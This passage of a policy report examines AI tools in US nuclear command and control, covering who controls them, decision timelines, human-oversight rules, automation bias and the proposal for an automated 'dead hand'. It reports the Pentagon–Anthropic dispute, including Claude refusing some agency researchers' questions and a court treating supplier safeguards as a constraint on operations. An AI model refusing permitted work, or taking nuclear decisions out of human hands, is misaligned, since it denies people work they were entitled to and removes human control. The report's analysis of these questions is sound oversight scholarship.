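Congressional negotiators on the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 wrote that they expected "clear improvements in lines of authority and decision-making" from STRATCOM's new role. Some improvements came quickly. Within a month of opening, the NC3 Enterprise Center had suggested changes to the schedules and capabilities of some programmes, so that new equipment would arrive before the old wore out. It was also testing a new way to report and fix faults, according to Air Force Magazine's *STRATCOM's New NC3 Center Suggests Program Changes*. Durham-Ruiz said the centre had been "much more successful" than earlier efforts at getting people to understand the network's shortfalls, but she was judging her own organisation, and the Pentagon was still reviewing some of its proposals.

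Outside assessments from 2026 are less favourable. Cortino and Murphy think the reform only partly fixed unclear and divided responsibilities, and they write that every part of the modernisation effort is over budget and behind schedule. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, also thinks too many responsibilities remain divided. He has advised the Pentagon on space policy, so he knows the subject well, but his main support for this point is an earlier paper he co-wrote.

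Recent audits do not settle how authority should be divided between STRATCOM and the services, because they address other subjects. GAO's annual review of individual weapons programmes in June 2025 pointed to possible cost and schedule problems in some NC3 systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. In January 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General began an audit of how well the department protects high-risk NC3 systems from cyberattack, according to its *Project Announcement* (2026).

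Cost overruns are also a poor measure of the reform, because large defence programmes often go over budget whether they have one owner or several. The Air Force buys the Sentinel missile by itself, and that programme is far over budget too. The gap in the plans for Looking Glass is better evidence, because it arose where one service's responsibility ended and another's began. The main reason for appointing a single commander was to prevent such gaps.

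STRATCOM has some influence that does not depend on buying power. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) reports that an instruction STRATCOM issued in 2020 prescribes how the services test nuclear weapons systems and produce the reliability and accuracy figures that war planners use. The tests cover command procedures as well as the weapons. A service therefore cannot choose how to measure the performance of a system it owns. According to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*, the command is also setting up an NC3 Innovation Alliance to work with companies and universities on new technology. This could help it learn what is possible before the services decide what to buy.

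The services still make important choices about the network. Global Strike Command is exploring a new digital radio link for Sentinel, which STRATCOM will have to fit into its wider design. The Air Force has also hired Scale AI to develop AI agents for the E-4C command aircraft, under a contract initially worth about $32 million, according to Geekweek's *AI na pokładzie samolotu dnia zagłady*. The Air Force has not disclosed what the agents will do.

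## Which AI tools, and which powers over them, have to be assigned

"AI for nuclear command" covers software that does very different jobs. The service that maintains a radio could sensibly control a program that predicts when the radio will fail, but that doesn't justify giving it control of a program that helps STRATCOM judge whether an attack is under way.

Not much of this software seems to be in use yet. Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon is giving AI for nuclear operations lower priority than AI for intelligence analysis, operational planning and office work.

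### Six jobs for AI

| Job | What the tool takes in | What it puts out | Who uses it | Distance from a launch decision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting sensor data | Tracks from infrared satellites | Tracks rated real or false | Missile-warning crews | Early, but it affects every later step | Tested |
| Assessing an attack | Satellite, radar and intelligence data | Alerts with confidence scores | Warning centres and commanders | Close: it shapes what the President hears | Sought from companies |
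| Planning and retargeting | The President's aims, target data, state of the forces | Draft options | STRATCOM planners | Close: it shapes the President's choices | In development |
| Managing forces and maintenance | Readiness reports and fault records | Forecasts of failures and availability | Services and STRATCOM | Far | Proposed for NC3, in use elsewhere in the military |
| Routing messages | Condition of each link | A path for the order | Communications crews | After the decision | Proposed |
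| Detecting intrusions | Network activity | Warnings of a possible break-in | Network defenders | Indirect, but a break-in could corrupt any other tool | Work under way |

The best-documented tool is a filter for the missile-warning satellites. Space Force crews track more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). That works out to five or six real events a month. The filter uses dozens of features, such as speed and altitude, to classify each track as real or false. In a study of more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80% of the false ones without discarding a real one. At that rate, crews would still see about 240 false alarms for each real event.

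The study is better evidence about false alarms than about missed missiles. If its tracks had the same mix as everyday ones, only about 83 of them were real. A filter that missed one real missile in 50 would have had nearly a one in five chance of missing none of them. The Space Force may have included more real events, but Sodders gives no breakdown. The Space Force planned to accept the software for use by early 2025, and no public source confirms that crews now rely on it.

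Descriptions of the filter also differ on whether operators would still see the tracks it doubts. Sodders writes that it would reduce the number of false events that operators see. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company developing it, told C4ISRNET that the software would flag a doubtful track and still present it to the operator. If the software hid the track instead, the operator would have no chance to overrule it. Whoever chooses between these settings may therefore have more influence over the warning than whoever chose the algorithm.

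A tool for assessing attacks would combine many more sources. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for software to combine video, satellite images, radar and classified reports into alerts with confidence scores. It wanted results within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The request covers space and missile threats in general, not nuclear command specifically.

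Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests using AI more narrowly, to compare a launch's heat with that of known missiles and to spot a faulty sensor before its readings cause an alarm. Agahi also points out that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, because that judgment depends on political and military context the software may lack.

Some claims in this area are inferences from contracts. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that AI for predicting and preventing missile launches is coming to the nuclear arsenal. Part of its evidence is a $200 million Air Force contract with the company Rhombus for an AI platform for "strategic decision making", but the contract's description does not mention nuclear forces. The magazine also reports that about 25,000 of the 32,000 predictions Rhombus's product made in 2023,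 or 78%, were accurate. That figure means little unless we know how hard the predictions were.

STRATCOM's General Cotton said in October 2024 that the command was developing AI-enabled decision-support tools. The next month he gave an example from planning, which TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes. If a President asked for something new, Cotton would need a couple of hours to work out how to do it, and he wanted to be able to offer options in a couple of minutes. He ruled out anything like the computer that takes over the missiles in the film *WarGames*.

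Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, go further and expect "adaptive targeting", in which software keeps re-ranking targets and strike options as new intelligence arrives. They acknowledge that they inferred many of the uses they describe, because much of the network is secret. They think it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. Those agreements are weak evidence, because they cover research and model evaluation, and neither the laboratories nor the agency runs the warning network or writes STRATCOM's plans.

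Maintenance is a less sensitive use. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told a conference in 2025 that AI could use past data to predict failures in communications systems and plan upgrades. Cotton wanted AI to show him the state of his forces more quickly. Saltini and colleagues report that automated systems already track nuclear readiness, but this tracking does not need machine learning.

Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command proposed a tool much nearer to the weapons. He told the same conference that AI should find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the national leadership to the forces that would fire. He argued that no human operator could pick a safe path when signals were going in a hundred directions and an enemy had compromised some of them. But he also wanted a human in the loop to make sure the data were right. Someone who cannot judge the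 paths probably could not check the software's choice in time. A routing tool could not cause a launch by choosing a bad path, but it could delay an order to fire or to stop.

Less is public about detecting intrusions, although Scharre and Depp name NC3 cybersecurity as an area where work has continued.

These tools would also pass their outputs to one another. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) quotes Cotton calling for research into "cascading effects" and the "indirect integration" of AI into nuclear decisions. A sorting tool could pass a false track to an assessment tool, which might raise the track's confidence score and lead a planning tool to propose a response. The President would see only the last result. An intelligence office might also buy a general-purpose tool without knowing that STRATCOM depended on its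 output.

### Eight powers over one tool

Controlling an AI tool involves at least eight powers, and different organisations can hold them:

- setting the requirement: what the tool must do and which errors are tolerable
- supplying data: which sensors and records it learns from and works on
- choosing the model: whose software to use, and which version
- approving it for use: whether it has passed the necessary tests
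- updating it: when to retrain or replace it, and with what
- deciding when operators may rely on it: for which tasks, and with how much checking
- switching it off: who can stop it, and what crews do instead
- answering for its errors: who has to explain a failure and correct it

STRATCOM sets the requirements for NC3 as a whole, but a tool can start elsewhere. The false-track filter began as an entry in a staff competition at Space Systems Command, the part of the Space Force that develops and buys its systems. The winning team, which looked after the existing warning satellites, received $3 million towards a $5.4 million project. Its leader, Anita McCorvey, said the prize let her avoid the "arduous" budget cycle. This was a sensible way to get a useful tool quickly, but the budget cycle also gives other organisations a chance to object.

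The power over data is already outside STRATCOM. In written answers before his confirmation, Admiral Correll identified the head of US Space Command, a separate combatant command, as the "Global Sensor Manager" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*). STRATCOM could therefore own an assessment tool and still depend on another commander for much of its data.

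The organisation that approves a tool can also differ from the one that buys it. Space Systems Command is building FORGE, a ground system to process missile-warning data. In September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron formally accepted a FORGE software delivery for its own operations (Space Operations Command, 2025). The Space Force has not described this software as AI, but the same procedure could apply to an AI tool.

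After a tool is approved, someone still has to decide how far people may trust it. The Defense Innovation Unit wanted its threat software to work with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop, or automatically. One commander could run the approved software automatically to follow satellites, while another using the same software required a person to confirm every missile alert.

Switching a tool off safely requires enough people to do the work without it. The false-track filter is supposed to fit into the current system without disturbing existing processing, so crews could presumably go back to working without it. They would then have 6,500 events a month to examine instead of about 1,300. If the Space Force had cut its crews in the meantime, nobody could safely switch the filter off.

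An organisation can also be held responsible for errors it had no power to prevent. The Air Force leaders who lost their jobs over the Minot and Taiwan incidents at least had authority over the units at fault. If a filter hid a real missile, investigators might blame the squadron that had accepted the filter, even though a contractor had trained the model on records that another organisation had chosen.

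### Why data and updates matter more than with a radar

A modern radar also runs on software, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a radar can pick up the echo from a missile that nobody has seen before, while a machine-learning filter classifies a track largely by its resemblance to earlier examples. Stengel said that when other countries change their weapons, the developers have to add the new ones to the filter's training. Until they do, the filter could classify an unfamiliar missile as a false alarm. It can therefore become less reliable without any part of it breaking.

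The choice of training examples matters for the same reason. McCorvey's team proposed using operational logs, which probably include past crews' judgments about which tracks were real. If those crews made a consistent mistake, the filter could learn it. The filter would also have only a few real events a month to learn from, and no records of a large nuclear attack. Developers would have to simulate one, which would build their assumptions about how an enemy would attack into the tool.

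Retraining a model to recognise a new missile better may make it worse at recognising an old one, because retraining can change how it responds to many kinds of track at once. A replacement radar component, by contrast, can be tested on its own. The Air Force modifies aircraft a few at a time, but a software update can reach every warning site on the same day, so a bad update could cause the same error at all of them.

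FORGE is designed to change often. "By design we should never be done," Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, who manages the programme, says in Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*. The system has to take in data from each new satellite, and in future from ground radars too. Groller's team considered procurement arrangements that would let them keep developing it indefinitely instead of moving to the usual maintenance phase.

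Maintaining an AI tool can change what it shows a commander about an attack, which weakens the usual distinction between administrative and operational control. A service that controls the tool's updates, or any contractor that writes them, therefore has some influence over operations.

### What the supplier can still control

Northrop Grumman, a traditional defence contractor, is building a filter for one customer. The military also buys general-purpose models from companies that have many other customers and their own rules about use. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with one of them, Anthropic, over how the military could use its Claude models.

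Anthropic restricted military use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It set these limits both in its contract and through safeguards built into the models, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose". The two sides could rewrite the contract quickly, but removing a safeguard built into a model may require the company to change the model itself.

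Part of the quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about a hypothetical missile attack. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration say Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view say the company had made an offer covering missile defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) also found that the two accounts differed starkly.

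Michael later connected the dispute to Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile-defence system, according to The Republic. None of this is evidence that the nuclear forces have ever used Claude. Whichever account is right, a buyer should have a written answer to Michael's question before a crisis.

*Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that defence leaders were startled to realise how indispensable Anthropic was to the military and that they might lose access to its technology.

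On 3 March Defense Secretary Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon exclude its products from defence contracts. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The rulings differed largely because the law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the other covers "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

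The appeals court's reasoning would also apply to other suppliers. It concluded that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could not access the model after delivery. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the government's evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

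The judges asked only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, and they deferred to the government on national security, so their ruling is weak evidence that Claude would fail in an operation. But they were right that a supplier's training choices stay in a model after the supplier loses access to it. This is also true of a supplier that sets no limits on military use, and its choices may be harder for the buyer to see.

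A government decision can also make a tool unavailable. The Pentagon set itself a deadline of 30 September 2026 to end its work with Anthropic. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. No public source shows that either model is used in a nuclear system. But a command that relied on a commercial model could lose it for weeks because of a decision by a department outside the military chain of command.

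Owning the software reduces this risk. The government will own FORGE, whose modular design should make it easier to change suppliers, and the Defense Innovation Unit wanted its threat software to be open source. If the military had its own copy of a model, it could keep using the model after a contract ended. It would still need people who could retrain the model, or a warning filter would gradually become outdated as other countries' missiles changed.

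### The grid to fill in

Each empty cell needs the name of an organisation, which may be a company. If two organisations share a power, the cell also needs a rule for whose decision prevails when they disagree.

| Power | Sorting sensor data | Assessing an attack | Planning and retargeting | Managing forces and maintenance | Routing messages | Detecting intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the requirement | | | | | | |
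| Supplying data | | | | | | |
| Choosing the model | | | | | | |
| Approving it for use | | | | | | |
| Updating it | | | | | | |
| Deciding when operators may rely on it | | | | | | |
| Switching it off | | | | | | |
| Answering for its errors | | | | | | |

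## How much time there is, and what the human must do

A missile attack leaves very little time for the person who is supposed to check an AI tool. The amount depends on where the missile comes from and how many organisations handle the warning before the President hears it.

### The clock for two attacks

An intercontinental missile takes at most half an hour to reach its target, as Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, pointed out in a January 2025 debate covered in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. A submarine close to the coast can strike much sooner. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoir, *An American Life* (1990), that Soviet submarines could have destroyed the White House in six or eight minutes.

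The budget below assumes 12 minutes for the submarine's missile, fired from about 2,000 km away on an ordinary arc. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile that uses its speed to travel as far as possible stays up for:

√(2*R*/*g*)

Here *R* is the range and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For 2,000 km this gives about 640 seconds, or just under 11 minutes, and the budget adds roughly a minute for engine burn. A missile on a flatter path would take less time and could arrive as quickly as Reagan feared.

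The two attacks also set different deadlines. If the intercontinental missiles are heading for the American silos, the President has to decide early enough for the Minuteman missiles to launch before the warheads arrive. If the submarine's missile is heading for Washington, the order only has to get out of the city before the missile arrives.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades, wrote that warning crews have about three minutes to reach a first assessment, and that missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after a President decides to launch. The crews work for the Space Force and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command that judges whether North America is under attack.

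| Step | Who acts | Intercontinental missile (minutes after launch) | Submarine missile (minutes after launch) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Space Force | 0–1 | 0–1 | Assumption |
| Crews assess the warning | Space Force and NORAD | 1–4 | 1–4 | Blair |
| Officers set up a conference and brief the President | Pentagon and STRATCOM | 4–8 | 4–8 | Assumption |
| The President decides | President | 8–23 | 8–10 | The time left over |
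| The order goes out | Pentagon, STRATCOM and, for the silos, launch crews | 23–28 | 10–12 | Blair for the silos; assumption for Washington |
| Silo missiles get clear | None | 28–30 | Does not apply | Assumption |

The President therefore has 15 minutes in one case and two in the other. Both are optimistic estimates, because they assume that the President is awake and near a telephone, every link works and nobody asks for anything to be repeated. Reagan thought he would have six minutes. If the submarine's missile took only eight minutes to arrive, the first three steps would take all eight, leaving the President no time to give an order from Washington.

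However, the United States does not have to meet these deadlines, because it could wait out the attack and retaliate later with its submarines at sea. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, mentions this option in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. The half-hour deadline applies to using the silo missiles, which are the easiest part of the force to destroy.

Part of the time for each step is spent passing information between organisations, from the satellite crews to NORAD, on to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, to the President, back to the Pentagon and out to the forces. Breaking Defense reports that staff in military operations centres may still type in information by hand or read it out over secure telephones. If we assume that each of these five handovers takes half a minute, together they take two and a half minutes. That hardly matters in a 30-minute attack, but in the 12-minute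 attack it is more than all the time allotted to the President.

Putting more of the chain under one command might save some of that time, but it would also remove a chance for someone new to examine the warning and doubt it.

### Who gets the minutes that software saves

AI could speed up comparing sensor data, estimating where a missile is going and preparing the briefing. Mineiro argued that this would give the President more time to decide. But software cannot slow the missile down, find the President or help a frightened person take in the briefing faster. Authenticating an order and turning keys are slow partly because the designers of those steps wanted people to do them.

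If software cut the assessment from three minutes to one and the briefing from four minutes to three, the President would have 18 minutes instead of 15 against the intercontinental missile, and five instead of two against the submarine-launched missile. The case for AI is therefore much stronger for the closer submarine attack, but people would also have less time in that attack to notice that the software was wrong.

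The gain against the intercontinental missile is smaller than it looks because confirmation also needs a radar, which cannot detect the missile until it rises above the horizon. Assuming that happens ten minutes after launch, a President who waits for confirmation has 13 minutes to decide, however fast the software is. Faster software would only bring the unconfirmed warning to the White House sooner. A coastal radar could detect the submarine's missile perhaps four minutes after launch, so the saved minutes would be more useful in that case.

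Someone has to decide who gets the minutes the tool saves. They could go to the President, to planners who want to prepare another option, or to the warning crews, who could use them to check the data without the tool. For an intercontinental missile, the crews have the best claim, since the President would otherwise spend much of that time waiting for the radar. For a submarine's missile, the President's need for time conflicts with the crews'. Two minutes is barely enough to make a decision, but five minutes of thought about a false alarm may be worse than two minutes about a warning that somebody has checked.

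The Defense Innovation Unit asked for alerts within five seconds of the data arriving. Under a requirement like that, all the time saved goes up the chain unless another rule reserves some of it for checking.

### What the rules require

Five texts set out, or would set out, what a person must do. ChinaTalk quotes the full relevant sentence of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, in AGORA's database of AI laws, reproduces Congress's policy. The White House published its account of President Biden's November 2024 meeting with Xi Jinping in Lima. The Congressional Research Service gave STRATCOM's position in January 2026, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) covers the newest proposal.

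| Text | Key words | Status | Must a person control the decision or order? | Must a person check the information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" | Policy of the previous administration | Yes | Apparently, if it is critical |
| Section 1638, 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Policy statement in law | Yes | No explicit rule for warning data |
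| US-China statement, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement | Yes, the decision | No |
| STRATCOM, as reported in 2026 | AI will "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human "in the loop" | Statement by a former commander | Yes | Unclear |
| Senate committee, 2026 | No AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Draft | Yes, the decision | No |

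The posture review is the most demanding. It applies "in all cases" and covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it. But it does not define "critical". A filter that hides doubtful tracks from a warning crew could be critical to what the President hears, even though it works several steps earlier.

Even people who helped bring about the sentence may read it more narrowly than it is written. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested in mid-2021 that the government rule out AI for nuclear decisions, and he recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea odd. He told ChinaTalk that AI has to be used throughout the command network and that the real issue is the decision to use the weapons. That policy is sensible, but it requires reading the word "informing" in some other way. The review may also have little force under a new administration.

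Section 1638 opens with a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen warning networks and make planning more efficient, and asks for particular care that AI does not make critical systems easier to compromise. The policy statement that follows also protects "the validation of communications from command authorities". That would apply to an AI tool that helped authenticate an order, but not obviously to one that rated satellite tracks. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* interprets the policy as allowing AI in early warning. Encode is an advocacy group that says it helped develop the provision, so its reading is useful evidence of what the supporters wanted.

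Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) describes Biden and Xi as having agreed to the same policy as the act. The sentence from Lima is much narrower, because it covers only the decision and not how anyone carries it out. Vaddi calls it a win that both governments' accounts of the meeting included the same sentence, but he would not call it an agreement.

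STRATCOM's wording has varied too. In October 2024 General Cotton spoke of the need for "a human decision in the loop", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). A human decision could mean the President's alone, whereas a human in the loop could be anyone from a satellite operator up. A later commander can also change either phrase without asking Congress.

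The Senate committee's draft would create a real prohibition, and a Republican majority accepted it into the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, which the committee's draft does not do. The draft largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill has two loopholes. Its ban applies "except as may be provided in another statute", and it exempts systems "that are not weapon systems" from its reviews of human judgment. A program that assesses an attack is not a weapon, but other passages of the bill seem to cover AI tools of every kind, so lawyers could argue either way about whether such a program is exempt.

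The same bill would make each approval valid for three years but also require testing after later changes. That testing would matter a great deal for software that developers update constantly. The office responsible for this testing faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut, according to the Arms Control Association.

The committee sent *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to the full Senate on 15 June. Democrats blocked it in July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). Congress was still negotiating the final version on 28 November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (2026). In early December, senators were still asking for unrelated provisions to be removed, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. The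 AI provisions could therefore still change or be dropped.

A House bill comes closer to requiring a check on the information itself. Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs want commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years after the bill becomes law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill concerns autonomous and AI-enabled weapons and exempts missile defence, so it would probably do little for nuclear warning as it stands. But the principle would be easy to apply there, by requiring a warning officer to confirm an AI assessment from the raw satellite or radar data before passing it on.

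Agahi supports such a rule with an example from conventional war, a strike on 28 February 2026 that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning about relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. A person who approves an attack on a building can correct a mistake about what the building is only if someone has checked.

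The rules also leave open how much a single approval covers. Vaddi imagines a President approving one attack option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find the targets themselves. No American nuclear weapon works this way now. The Lima sentence might permit this because the President would have made the decision, but the review's requirement for a human in every critical action would be much harder to satisfy.

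### The proposal for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two deterrence specialists with long ties to the Air Force, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were shortening the time between warning and impact so much that a President might be unable to respond. They suggested an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack, decide and direct the forces, so an enemy would gain nothing by killing the President first.

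This argument is serious because, if a submarine-launched missile arrives in eight minutes, even a perfectly designed chain of human beings cannot get an order out of Washington in time. The proposal also keeps some human choice, since a President would choose the responses in advance. On a loose reading, that might count as human control over the decision. But the proposal would conflict with section 1638, because no person would take a positive step to carry the decision out.

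Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea within weeks. He said nobody supported military AI more strongly than he did, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated. His opinion carries some weight because his job was to get the armed forces to use more AI.

An enemy that destroyed Washington in eight minutes would still face missile submarines it could not find, and a surviving successor to the president could order them to fire hours later. The United States can therefore protect its ability to retaliate by protecting successors and their communications with the submarines, without automating any decision. Even the Soviet leadership, which had more to fear from an attack on its capital, chose not to let its backup system, Perimeter, order a launch automatically.

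The other difficulty is false alarms. If an accidental launch and an enemy attack would do similar harm, a dead hand is worth having only if it reduces the yearly chance of an attack by more than the yearly chance that it fires by mistake. That reduction is probably small, because American submarines already deter most of the attacks a dead hand is meant to deter. Nobody can measure the chance of a mistaken launch, because the system would have to work in a war that has never happened.

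Paul Scharre, who opposed Mineiro in the 2025 debate, made this point about much more modest tools. He said a warning system trained without data from a real nuclear war could work well in peacetime and then fail in a crisis that produced conditions absent from its training data. He also said AI cannot adapt to anything new, which is too sweeping for today's general-purpose models, but his narrower point holds for a filter that learns from old satellite tracks. Neither Mineiro nor Scharre wanted AI to decide on a launch, so their practical disagreement is about warning and assessment.

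### What Petrov had that a checker needs

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he wasn't sure. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

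Petrov had to decide whether the information was good enough to pass on as genuine. He controlled no weapons, and a wrong report from him would not have started a war by itself. A rule that puts a human only at the launch decision would not have required a human to do his job.

In later interviews, he gave several reasons for his doubt. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. The separate ground radars showed nothing. He also thought his engineering training helped, because the other officers on the rota were professional soldiers who had learned to follow orders.

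An officer checking an AI assessment would need much the same things. The most important is probably a source of information that does not pass through the software. If the software has merged the satellite and radar data into one confidence score, a second officer looking at the score knows no more than the first. The officer also needs to know how the software tends to fail, and to have permission to report a doubt without having to prove it. Petrov received a reprimand for failing to complete his log during the alarm, which would not have encouraged other officers to report their doubts.

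The radars could not have detected an American missile immediately, so each minute without a detection gave Petrov stronger evidence that the alert was false. Software that sent the alert and its high rating directly to the top of the chain of command would have saved time by removing the delay that allowed this evidence to build.

Still, Petrov's judgment is a poor model in one respect, because good checks cannot depend on the officer on duty having the right hunch. His best-known reason, that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, would not have helped in the American false alarm of 1979, when screens showed a large attack. It could also have led him to dismiss a small real attack, and an enemy might send only five missiles to kill a government.

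### How people treat advice from a machine

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. No published experiment has tested it on American missile-warning crews using a real AI tool, but experiments on other people suggest how large the effect can be and which remedies are unlikely to help much.

The study closest to a military setting is *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues. In two experiments, more than 500 people saw a rapid series of aerial images labeled enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images again without its label, classified it from memory and heard a robot's opinion. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed, people reversed their answer in most cases,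 and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

The task was deliberately hard, and the participants were civilians who risked nothing. But they formed their own judgment before hearing the robot's, which is often suggested as a way to prevent automation bias. That was not enough here, presumably because they had nothing more to look at when the robot disagreed.

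Training does not seem to be a complete remedy either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%, though the doctors were free to ignore the advice. The size of the gap is uncertain with only 44 participants, but the result is still worrying because the doctors knew the subject and had learned how such models go wrong.

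Experience may help more than a short course. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew more. The sample is large but again drawn from the general public, so the study is better evidence of how trust varies with knowledge than of how well a trained crew would perform.

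Time pressure is the condition that matters most for a missile warning, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases bad advice led them to change a correct estimate. A time limit did not make this happen more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. However, the experts were doing a familiar task, and a laboratory time limit is not comparable to having four minutes to warn a President.

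Two of these experiments also made bad advice far more common than it would be in a good warning tool. Rare errors are probably harder to catch. A crew using the Space Force's false-track filter might agree with it thousands of times a month and be right almost every time, so the crew would get very little practice disagreeing. Commanders could provide that practice by inserting known errors into exercises, and they could measure how often crews find them.

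Distrust can also do harm. A crew that ignored a good filtering tool would lose the time it saves, and in an attack the crew might waste minutes doubting a true warning. The aim should be for people to agree with the tool when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Exercises can measure how often they do each, but only if someone knows the correct answer independently of the tool.

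## Checking AI advice: separate models, testing and withdrawal

An officer who doubts an AI tool's advice needs something to compare it with. A second AI tool could provide that comparison if it does not make the same mistakes. So whoever allocates control has to decide whether NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon should share one tool or use several that different teams built independently.

A single tool gives every command the same picture, so nobody loses time in a crisis working out why two screens differ. It also costs less to buy, test and update. But any error in it reaches every command at once, so agreement among the commands can't help detect it. With separate tools, an error in one may show up as a disagreement. However, the tools could also disagree during a real attack, when officers would have only minutes to resolve the disagreement.

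This choice predates machine learning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) notes that automation has been part of nuclear operations for decades. In 1979, American warning computers produced a false alarm that every command saw, and in 1980 they produced another that each command saw differently.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

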